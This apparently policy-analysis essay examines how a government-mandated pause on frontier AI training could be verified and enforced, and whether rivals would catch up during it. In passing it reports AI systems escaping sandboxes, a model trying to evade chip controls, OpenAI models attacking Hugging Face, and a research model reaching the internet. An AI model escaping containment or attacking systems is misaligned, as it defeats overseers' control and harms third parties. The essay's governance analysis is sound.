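AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing" and has objected to anything that could hold the industry back. But his administration is putting more pressure on companies. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, although the accord they signed in September was voluntary.

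Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With 56 senators, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, up to 31 and 11 more than the Democrats will have. A bill letting the government block unsafe releases might attract that support after another serious incident. A bill requiring a halt to training is much less likely to become law while Trump is president, unless he changes his mind.

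## How could a mandated pause be monitored and enforced?

A government that ordered a pause would have to verify that companies had stopped. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things outsiders might want to check, including the details of a training run, the safety tests a company ran and the amount of compute it used. Most proposals for a pause focus on compute, because a large training run is much harder to hide than the code and ideas behind it. Such a run needs many expensive chips from a few suppliers, uses as much electricity as a small city and lasts for months. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

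### How many chips would a forbidden run need?

A frontier training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 100 days on about 145,000 chips if each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second. That speed is about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a unit of measurement. Each chip would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations over the 100 days.

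Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If they cut the compute needed to a third every year, after five years they will need 243 times less, and about 600 chips will be enough to train such a model. If they cut it to a sixth every year, they will need 7,776 times less, and about 20 chips will be enough.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years | After five years |
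|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 145,000 | 111,000 | 86,000 | 39,000 |
| 3 times | 145,000 | 48,000 | 16,000 | 600 |
| 6 times | 145,000 | 24,000 | 4,000 | 20 |

The example assumes that chips get no faster, that the run always lasts 100 days and that a violator learns of every improvement immediately. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments. It is also for a model as capable as today's best, and a more capable model would need more chips. A pause that covered research would slow the improvement, so the table includes an illustrative rate of 1.3.

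The real rate is very uncertain. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates it at roughly threefold a year on the most demanding tests. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. At 60-fold a year, about 40 chips would be enough after two years. A government's checks based on counting chips might therefore work for several years or for hardly any time.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should try to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, because controlling it afterwards would be far harder. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. No company can yet prove to outsiders that it has deleted every copy.

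### Where the draft treaty sets its limits

Aaron Scher, a colleague of Barnett's, and several co-authors published a draft treaty in 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development. People could go on using existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the draft's limits:

- a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP;
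- a ban on further training of an existing model, known as post-training, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP;
- monitoring of training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP;
- monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

The ban would start at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of the run in the example and one tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The 16-chip limit fits the ban fairly well, because 16 chips would need almost five years to reach that total at the speed assumed above. But they would pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could carry out a run that the treaty meant to monitor, and nobody would know unless the owner declared it.

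Three other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set looser limits. One would ban runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the other two would ban runs above 10<sup>27</sup> and require a licence above 10<sup>25</sup>. The last two would allow the run in the example with a licence. A high limit interferes less with useful work and leaves fewer sites to inspect. But as *AI breakout time* points out, it also lets existing models get closer to the danger level, which shortens the time a violator would need to reach it.

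### Registering chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divide monitoring into three problems. Inspectors must make sure chips already under supervision are used within the rules, newly made chips go only to supervised sites, and nobody has a hidden stock of chips. For each problem, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the scale of violation below which the available measures stop working.

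New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Governments could give every AI chip a number at the factory and record each transfer until it reached a supervised data centre. If the register failed, they could halt production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these controls to keep working even when fewer chips are enough to violate the pause, although it is easier to steal 20 chips from a shipment than 20,000.

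In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rated how ready each kind of check was. High means no technical obstacle remains, medium means the method still needs a lot of work, and low means nobody has a working prototype. They rated tracking shipments through manufacturers high and chips that report their own location low. The ratings are preliminary estimates and do not cover whether governments would agree to the checks.

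A register that starts now would miss the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is almost seven times as many as the run in the example needs, though those chips are unlikely to be in one place.

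Fithian is more confident about finding chips, because they leave long paper trails and an American business that hid a $10 million purchase from the tax authorities would lose a valuable deduction. That reasoning works for ordinary companies but not for smugglers or for governments, which pay no tax. Barnett warns that a government expecting a pause might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let anyone count the chips in its military data centres.

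### Finding hidden data centres

Under most proposals, owners would declare their data centres and inspectors would visit them. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections as highly ready. To find undeclared sites, inspectors would need satellite images, electricity records and tips, and then a right to enter. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever done so, which suggests that governments may hesitate to accuse each other even when a treaty lets them.

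Satellites work well only for monitoring large sites. In one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, satellite-image software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling equipment that is conspicuous for the size of the building, whereas a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

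There are also more places to search as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 2023 estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. In the example, the forbidden run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about two and a half years if methods improved threefold a year, and after about a year and a half if they improved sixfold.

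The 10,000-chip figure is rough and comes from a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may do much better, but a country that deliberately hid a site could make their job much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They point out that searching matters most when an agreement begins. If the controls on new chips work, a hidden stock can't grow, and its chips will gradually wear out.

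### Telling training from inference

Inspectors may know where every chip is but not what it is being used for. If a pause let companies keep serving customers, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training on the same hardware.

In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data in step, so their power use and network traffic differ from those of a service that answers separate requests. Inspectors could measure both from outside the chip. They could also ask the company to declare what each group of chips had done, then repeat a sample of that work on equipment they trusted and compare the results.

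*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a demanding standard for such checks. To be confident that they would slow training substantially, its author would want at least one of the following:

- proof that the declared work accounts for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation;
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run would lose its progress;
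- repeating enough of the work to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs' capacity for hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Barnett and colleagues still give a high rating to monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level. The two judgements are compatible because that category includes cruder measures, such as switches that turn chips off and limits on the connections between chips.

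Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on a crude last resort. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power and make sure it stays off. This would stop training at a declared site, but customers would lose the service too. Better checks would make a pause less disruptive, and governments would be more likely to accept it.

Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to classify because the model's attempts at its tasks are inference. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that how the growth in inference affects governance depends on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train models internally. A ban on pretraining alone would be easier to check than one that also covered reinforcement learning.

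*Beyond Training* questions whether limits on training are enough. A company can make a weaker model perform much better by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. According to the paper, this can bring a model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP up to frontier level. Barnett accepts that inspectors might then have to monitor inference too, but he notes that if dangerous results required a lot of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

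### Building the rule into the chip

Chips could enforce part of a pause themselves. A chip might stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence every few weeks, or it might limit how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The regulator could then stop a violator without sending anyone to the site.

Nobody has such a system ready. Barnett and colleagues gave these mechanisms a low rating in 2025, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still found that the enforcement mechanisms were mostly policy proposals that engineers could not yet build. The paper adds that most proposals can only allow or block an activity, and that they guard against people who should not have the chip. A frontier model running on the chip might also try to get around the controls. The paper therefore calls for a way to slow a chip gradually, at a level the model can't reach,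 which is a sensible precaution after the sandbox escapes of 2026.

These chip controls would not cover the millions of chips already in use unless engineers could add them through software, which is easier to tamper with than hardware. A government could also spend years trying to defeat the controls on chips in its own buildings. Barnett thinks the controls must withstand attacks by states before rival governments can rely on them.

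### Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers

People inside a company can notice things that instruments miss, such as a team that no longer appears on the organisation chart. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a similar scheme for AI, called Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies and could read, but not change, their internal messages, code and records of chip use.

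Inspectors at AI companies could check compliance with detailed rules that satellites can't monitor, such as limits on post-training or a ban on letting AI do AI research by itself. This approach relies on monitoring systems that companies already have, so it needs little new technology. But even inspectors who can't copy files could remember what they read, so both governments would worry about handing over trade secrets and military information. Inspectors at known companies also would not find a project hidden elsewhere.

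A less intrusive version has support within the industry. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and researchers including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They called for auditors inside the leading companies and for someone to monitor high-stakes experiments, with the power to stop them. Companies would also have to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast they are progressing, how they divide their research spending and when they use AI to make high-stakes research decisions. All signed in a personal capacity, so their support does not commit their employers.

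Whistleblowers are among the few sources that might reveal a secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. A reward and a safe way to report might have persuaded one of He Jiankui's confidants to speak up before the gene-edited twins were born. These measures would be less effective against a military project with a small, carefully chosen staff.

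### Restricting research

If a pause limited compute but let research continue, better methods would undermine it, as the worked example shows. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on research, but does not decide which research a treaty should ban.

Such limits would be hard to enforce because many discoveries take very little hardware. According to a study by Barnett that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips or the equivalent. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But methods that work in small tests often fail in large models, so a secret team would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

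The number of people worth monitoring is also fairly small. Scher estimates that tens of thousands could contribute to frontier research. If governments made the banned research a crime, he suggests, total effort might fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, although he calls this speculative. Progress might not slow by the same proportion, because the people most willing to break the law might include some of the best researchers.

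Scher favours monitoring known companies with AI tools that read their code and report only suspected violations, which would keep most of their secrets from human inspectors. Inspectors would also check that large training runs used no important new methods. A secret team might still discover such a method but could not use it on a monitored cluster. Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find such teams. He would also use polygraph results, but only as a reason to investigate further, because scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

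A pause becomes harder to monitor and enforce once AI can do the research. A secret project today needs chips and experts, who may reveal it, but a project run by AI would need only the chips. AI models are also easier to copy and harder to trace than people. However, according to Scher, monitoring an AI model raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a scientist.

These checks are the most open to abuse. Scher acknowledges that a government could use them to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate research. Even an honest government would have to read unpublished papers and question scientists about their work. The United States already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, but that subject is narrow and has few civilian uses, while AI research overlaps with much of computer science. Biologists accepted a far smaller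 restriction in 1974, when they voluntarily deferred two types of experiment.

### Which failures would be permanent?

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and sorts them by how easily each could be reversed. Governments could reverse political failures, such as refusing to accept inspections or failing to punish violations. They would find it difficult to regain control of chips that had spread widely, or to stop companies from training models across many small sites once those companies had learned how. It would be almost impossible to undo the discovery of more efficient methods or the release of a dangerous model's weights.

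Barnett advises governments to prepare now for a pause, even though they may never order one. He wants them to locate existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, fund research on monitoring, and require companies to report what their models can do. They would also discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

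He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That is a reason to act early, but it also means no evidence could show that a precaution is premature. The case is strongest for measures that impose little burden or serve another purpose, such as locating chips, which also helps enforce export controls. Discouraging sales to small buyers has a clearer drawback, because it would make smaller companies and universities dependent on the largest cloud providers.

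### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities proposed a "hardwired pause" that would make most of this monitoring unnecessary in the long run. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Fithian and two others in the group, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, argued in an article published by Mint that the pause could last a decade or more.

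To train a model, a chip must calculate how to change the weights and then store the new values. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations used for training and specialise in those used to answer requests. In one version, the manufacturer builds the weights of an approved model into the circuits, so the chip can run only that model. Such chips already exist, but buyers have little reason to choose them while a better model comes out every few months, a drawback that a pause would remove.

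The researchers think cheating would be difficult because frontier training requires so much hardware. To go much beyond today's models, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade everyone that the chips were doing something else. While factories switched to the new chips, governments would register and monitor the old training chips, then phase them out. Customers would still have AI services, and scientists could use training chips for openly declared work at a few sites under international supervision.

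The transition is the plan's weakest point. Designing and mass-producing a new chip usually takes years, and until then governments would have to monitor millions of existing chips with the immature methods described above. Fithian acknowledged that the tools need time before they are "really solid", and the three researchers accept that the pause might fail without a thorough enough count of existing chips. Barnett and colleagues give inference-only hardware a medium rating, so the new chips also need more work.

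Inference-only chips would also allow some kinds of progress to continue. Holliday says they would prevent AI from improving itself by training new models. But companies could still get more from an approved model by giving it better tools or more computing time per task, and an AI model that can do research could run on these chips while looking for more efficient training methods. Anyone with a hidden stock of training chips could then use any better methods it found.

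Building a model into a chip also raises a safety problem. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in the model, they could filter its answers or replace the chip, but they could not retrain the built-in model. Chips that load approved models from memory would be easier to repair but probably easier to misuse. The three researchers also warn that companies whose models governments approved could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them.

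Both the United States and China would have to agree for the plan to last the full ten years. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might interest China, but he says political will may be the hardest part. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that Chinese researchers were resisting calls for a slowdown and preferred targeted safeguards. Their reaction gives little reason to expect an early agreement, though they do not speak for the Chinese government.

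The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty could hold even if both countries signed it. There were five recognised nuclear powers when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The article credits restraint mostly to the United States' promise to defend its allies. Eichengreen and his co-authors read this history more hopefully. Four new nuclear powers in over 50 years is a better result than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he said there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. But the treaty alone did not limit the spread, and countries that gave up frontier training would also want something in return, such as guaranteed access to approved models.

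### Penalties for a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten's study covers detection but not what should happen next. The first step would probably be to check that the alarm was genuine. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres a month and one of them is breaking the rules. If their test catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sites, it will produce about ten false alarms a month, and only about one alarm in 12 will be real. An automatic penalty would therefore punish mostly innocent companies. Inspectors would need the power to switch off the suspected chips briefly while they looked more closely.

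As in the two-company game, the expected fine has to exceed the gain from continuing, which could be very large for an AI company. The example run would cost about $700 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, and a company would start it only if it expected to earn more than that. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make no difference. A fine set as a percentage of worldwide revenue, as in the EU's AI Act, is a stronger deterrent, but a company that hopes to dominate the industry may accept even that, and one with little money can't pay a very large fine.

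Taking away a company's chips or cloud access punishes it and also stops the training run. AI companies rent much of their computing power, so a government could order a data centre's owner to cut off a customer. The government would need clear legal authority and a way to protect people who depend on the company's products. Inspectors could protect them by disconnecting only the chips the company had used for training and leaving inference running under supervision.

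Personal liability can deter managers who might treat a fine as a business expense. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, with criminal penalties for certifying a report they know to be false. Scher suggests having five or more employees from different parts of an AI company regularly sign statements that it is doing no banned research. He doubts this would stop a determined violator, but it would make banned research harder to hide, because each employee would have to decide whether to risk prosecution for the company's sake.

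No court can reliably punish a powerful state, but other governments could refuse to sell chips to a country that broke an agreement, or stop supplying and servicing its chipmaking machines. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a procedure like this that could be used against them, and without one, either could veto UN sanctions.

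If either of those two countries broke the pause, the main penalty would be that the other also resumed development. Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that this threat can sustain cooperation, because a government would weigh the immediate gain from cheating against what it would lose if the agreement collapsed. The threat works only if the other side detects the violation before the violator has gained a decisive lead.

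Barnett says that in extreme cases governments might have to stop a violator by military force. He recognises that leaders might be unwilling to threaten this, but expects that those worried enough to restrain their own companies would also act against violators abroad. That seems too confident, because a pause at home costs money and might lose leaders votes, while an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war.

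### Which checks could a company adopt by itself?

A company that paused voluntarily could use several of these methods immediately. It could give embedded evaluators its chip-use records, and the firms that rent chips to it could confirm those records. Anthropic, for example, gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Both have invested in Anthropic, so they are not ideal witnesses, but they would be hard to deceive about chips in their own buildings.

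Some internal tools would also help. OpenAI's monitoring can trigger an automatic pause when staff fail to resolve an alert in time, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built something similar. These tools can catch a misbehaving model, but they cannot prove to outsiders that managers are keeping their promise, because the managers control the tools.

A company can let inspectors into its own facilities, but it can withdraw that permission later, and it can't give anyone the power to search a rival. It could make withdrawal costly by depositing money with an independent trustee and forfeiting it if evaluators found that the company had resumed development early.

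| Type of check | What a company could offer by itself | What needs a law or a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | A list of the chips it owns and rents | A register of every owner's chips, and control of chip factories |
| Inspections | Visits by invitation | Surprise visits, and searches for undeclared sites |
| Telling training from inference | Records of chip use, and samples of work for inspectors to repeat | The same checks on unwilling rivals, and the power to switch chips off |
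| Controls in the chip | A lock on its own chips, with an outsider holding the key | A requirement for all new chips |
| Auditors and whistleblowers | Evaluators, a safe reporting channel and signed statements | Power to compel evidence, and rewards paid from penalties |
| Limits on research | Outside review of its own experiments | Limits on other companies, universities and governments |
| Penalties | Money it would forfeit to a trustee | Fines, loss of chips, prosecution and sanctions |

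## Would rivals catch up during a pause, or progress jump when it ends?

A government can enforce a pause only on companies under its control. Critics object that everyone else would continue, so a company that paused would lose its lead to a rival, and the United States would lose its lead to China. Some also expect chips and ideas to accumulate during a pause, so that progress would jump when it ended.

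### How large are the leads?

Leads between American companies can be very short. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of capability, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 31 March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's o1, the previous record holder, by two points. Two points is less than two months of progress at that rate, and the two models' margins of error overlap. Sixteen days later, OpenAI took the record back with o3.

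Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at about four to eight months, a little shorter than Amodei's six to 12. But Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap had largely closed, citing Stanford University's AI Index, which found a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. Both kinds of estimate can be right, because when several models score near the top of a test, a difference of a few per cent may represent months of work.

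Measuring a gap in months is also hard. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so an American model seldom has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. Analysts can compare the Chinese model with the next better American model, the next worse one, or a smooth line drawn through the scores, and their choice affects the estimate a good deal. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months of progress.

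### Why a follower may slow down

A follower makes some of its progress by copying the leader's published methods, stealing unpublished ones, or training its own model on the leader's answers (distillation). If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though the lead is only four to eight months. A pause could also give American companies time to improve their security. They cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government, so if they raced to build a much more powerful model, China might steal it almost immediately.

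A pause by one company has much less of this effect, because followers can copy from the other leading companies instead.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower. The follower's monthly progress is the sum of what it gains from its own research and from copying the leader. Its research speeds up as it gets more chips and better models. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer.

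If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches a halted leader after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months. Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 13.2 per cent, the follower catches up in 12 months. It would take six months at its original speed, but copying slows as the gap shrinks.

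In Gan's main calibration, the follower's own research can speed up. Copying then closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and initially provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured that share; Gan calculated it from the AI Futures Project's 12-month catch-up time and a lead of six months. If copying provided only 41 per cent, a follower six months behind would catch up in 7.6 months.

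The leader does not have to stop completely. In the calibration, it would keep its lead if it used just 0.86 per cent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. If it used only 0.5 per cent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. But a leader that slowed this much would be only just ahead for much of the time and would have little chance to react if the follower sped up.

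### The response window

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other openly, but each may fear that the other will resume in secret. Arms control experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. For an AI pause, Gan uses the "response window", which is the time a secret project by the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level, minus the time the leader would need to restart.

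The response window shrinks during a pause because computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in Gan's models. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed.

Gan then asks how long both governments would choose to keep the pause. In his example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep it and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and the cheating country gets 1, as in a race. If the probability of being caught is *p*, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which falls to the 2.5 from keeping the pause when *p* reaches about 32 per cent.

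As the window shortens, inspectors must work faster to keep that 32 per cent chance of finding a violation in time, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At the price Gan assumes, monitoring costs more than that once the window falls below 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
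|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | It cannot start |

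Matching safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. The example ends at 31.8 months, but cooperation does not necessarily fail then. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, so a secret project that started later would not catch up before the leader restarted.

These dates are illustrations. Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring himself, and he says the values he puts on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all of its output.

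The results also depend on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. The game uses a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario behind Gan's other results uses 80 per cent. With the scenario's risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible at first. The pause could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If Gan starts from a lower estimate of the danger, the pause could hold for almost no time.

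Even where cheating counts as deterred in the game, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection in time. Those odds may be acceptable to a government that treats the example as a bet it can make many times, but not to one that thinks a single loss would be final. However, a follower that cheated from the first day would not necessarily win. In Gan's simulation, it passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts.

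If chips accumulate, inspectors will have less time to catch a violation, so an agreement that was safe in its first year may not be safe in its third. This reasoning is more convincing than any particular date. Governments could plan for the shrinking window by requiring faster inspections each year or by limiting growth in the number of chips.

### When one country slows alone

A rule that makes one country's AI safer can make the world less safe if a rival keeps racing. Gan tests two of the options that the AI Futures Project proposed for the United States: a limit on monthly risk and a rule that researchers may use only older models. Without a rival, the risk limit would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-models rule would cut it to 68 per cent. With a rival racing, the risk limit would raise the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per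 cent, and the older-models rule would raise it to 87 per cent.

Both rules slow the leader most when its AI models are already very capable. The follower then nearly catches up, and two countries have highly dangerous AI models instead of one. Other measures work better in the model because they slow the leader earlier. A 12-month pause with the spare computing power used for safety reduces the global probability to 29 per cent. Limiting capability research to 5 per cent of computing power and giving 25 per cent to safety reduces it to 41 per cent.

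Those lower figures depend on the generous assumption that the first country to build AI surpassing top human experts somehow ends the danger from the other. If the other country's development remains dangerous, the 12-month pause reduces the global probability only from 99 to 94 per cent.

The AI Futures Project suggests relaxing the risk limit if China raced ahead, which Gan's simulation does not allow. But the two analyses do conflict over timing. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when progress is most dangerous and capable models could help with safety research. Gan's results suggest that this is also the worst time for one country to slow down alone. A government that wants extra time at that stage therefore has a strong reason to seek an agreement first.

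### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Chips and methods that accumulate during a pause are called an overhang. A company that could not train new models might still buy chips to serve customers, and its researchers might still find better methods. When the pause ended, the company could use all of these at once to train new models. Critics therefore fear that a pause would replace steady progress, which people can adapt to, with a sudden jump.

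Gan's assumptions allow a rough calculation for a pause that stops capability research but not the growth in chips. Computing power quadruples in a year, but research speed only doubles because of diminishing returns. At full speed, the transition from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts takes 18 months in his models. A pause at the beginning of that period shortens what follows:

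| Length of the pause | Time needed after it ends | Overall delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

Progress would jump when the pause ended, but a three-year pause would still delay the end point by almost two years. The jump would squeeze 18 months of progress into less than four months, leaving companies and governments little time to test each new model or respond to problems.

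If research on methods also continued, the jump would be larger. Suppose that during a one-year pause, computing power grows fourfold and methods improve threefold. A training run that would have taken 100 days before the pause could take about eight days after it. Real projects would not speed up that much, because people would still have to prepare data, run experiments and test the results.

Supporters of a pause reply that chips would accumulate more slowly during one. Investors pay for data centres partly because they expect better models, so a long pause could make them spend less. This is plausible, but customers already use a great deal of AI, and serving them takes the same chips. The reply is weakest for a short pause, since companies order chips and build data centres years ahead. A better answer to the overhang is to end the pause with a limit on training compute that rises gradually.

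How much overhang there would be depends on who pauses and what they stop:

| | One company stops training | One country stops training | An agreement stops training and the production of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could catch up | Rivals at home, within weeks or months | Foreign rivals, in about a year on the AI Futures Project's estimate | Secret projects using existing chips |
| What accumulates | The company's own chips and unused ideas | Chips throughout the country's industry, and methods unless research stops too | Mainly methods, if research continues |
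| What happens at the end | The company can learn from its rivals, and the frontier hardly jumps | A faster advance, especially after a long pause | A slower restart, because chips are scarce |

So for a single company, losing its place matters much more than overhang. A country faces both problems. Stopping the production of AI chips would largely solve the overhang and keep the response window from shrinking, but the United States could not do it alone because Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. It would also cause the most disruption, since customers would run short of computing power and factories that closed for years could lose the staff and suppliers they needed to reopen. Making inference-only chips, as in the proposed hardwired pause, would keep the factories working without adding to the supply of training chips.

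### Would the extra time make AI safer?

Delay is worth its cost only if the time reduces the danger. Gan separates the danger of having a model from the danger of training a stronger one. His formula for the danger of catastrophe in a given month is (*h* + *kv*)e<sup>−*S*</sup>:

- *h* is the monthly danger of having a model at the current level of capability;
- *k* is the danger of each step to a higher level;
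- *v* is the speed at which capability rises;
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge.

A pause on training reduces *v* to zero, which removes the danger of taking another step while the pause lasts. But *h* remains, because people can still misuse existing models and those models can still act in ways their developers did not intend. OpenAI had already trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, so pausing the next run would not have prevented the attack, although better containment might have.

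Only an increase in *S* makes development safer after the pause. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which reduces the danger at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Under the formula, safety researchers would have to cut the danger to about a thirteenth to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 10 per cent.

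At the normal rate, that would take about 30 months, leaving aside the danger from existing models during the pause. If the leader moved all its capability research compute to safety, it would take about 14 months, slightly longer than the year the United States might have before China caught up. If researchers learned only a tenth as much each month as Gan assumes, it would take almost 12 years even with the extra compute, which is far longer than one country could pause without giving up the lead.

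Gan set the productivity of safety research by assumption, not from experiments, so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, a figure the AI Futures Project had suggested for a different policy. His model assumes that time makes AI safer, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

The formula also assumes that lessons from today's models apply fully to stronger ones. OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt this. Astra stayed within its permitted targets in the company's own test, yet one of OpenAI's research models reached the internet the same month Astra went on sale. Safety work during a pause would be more convincing if researchers correctly predicted what a stronger model would do.

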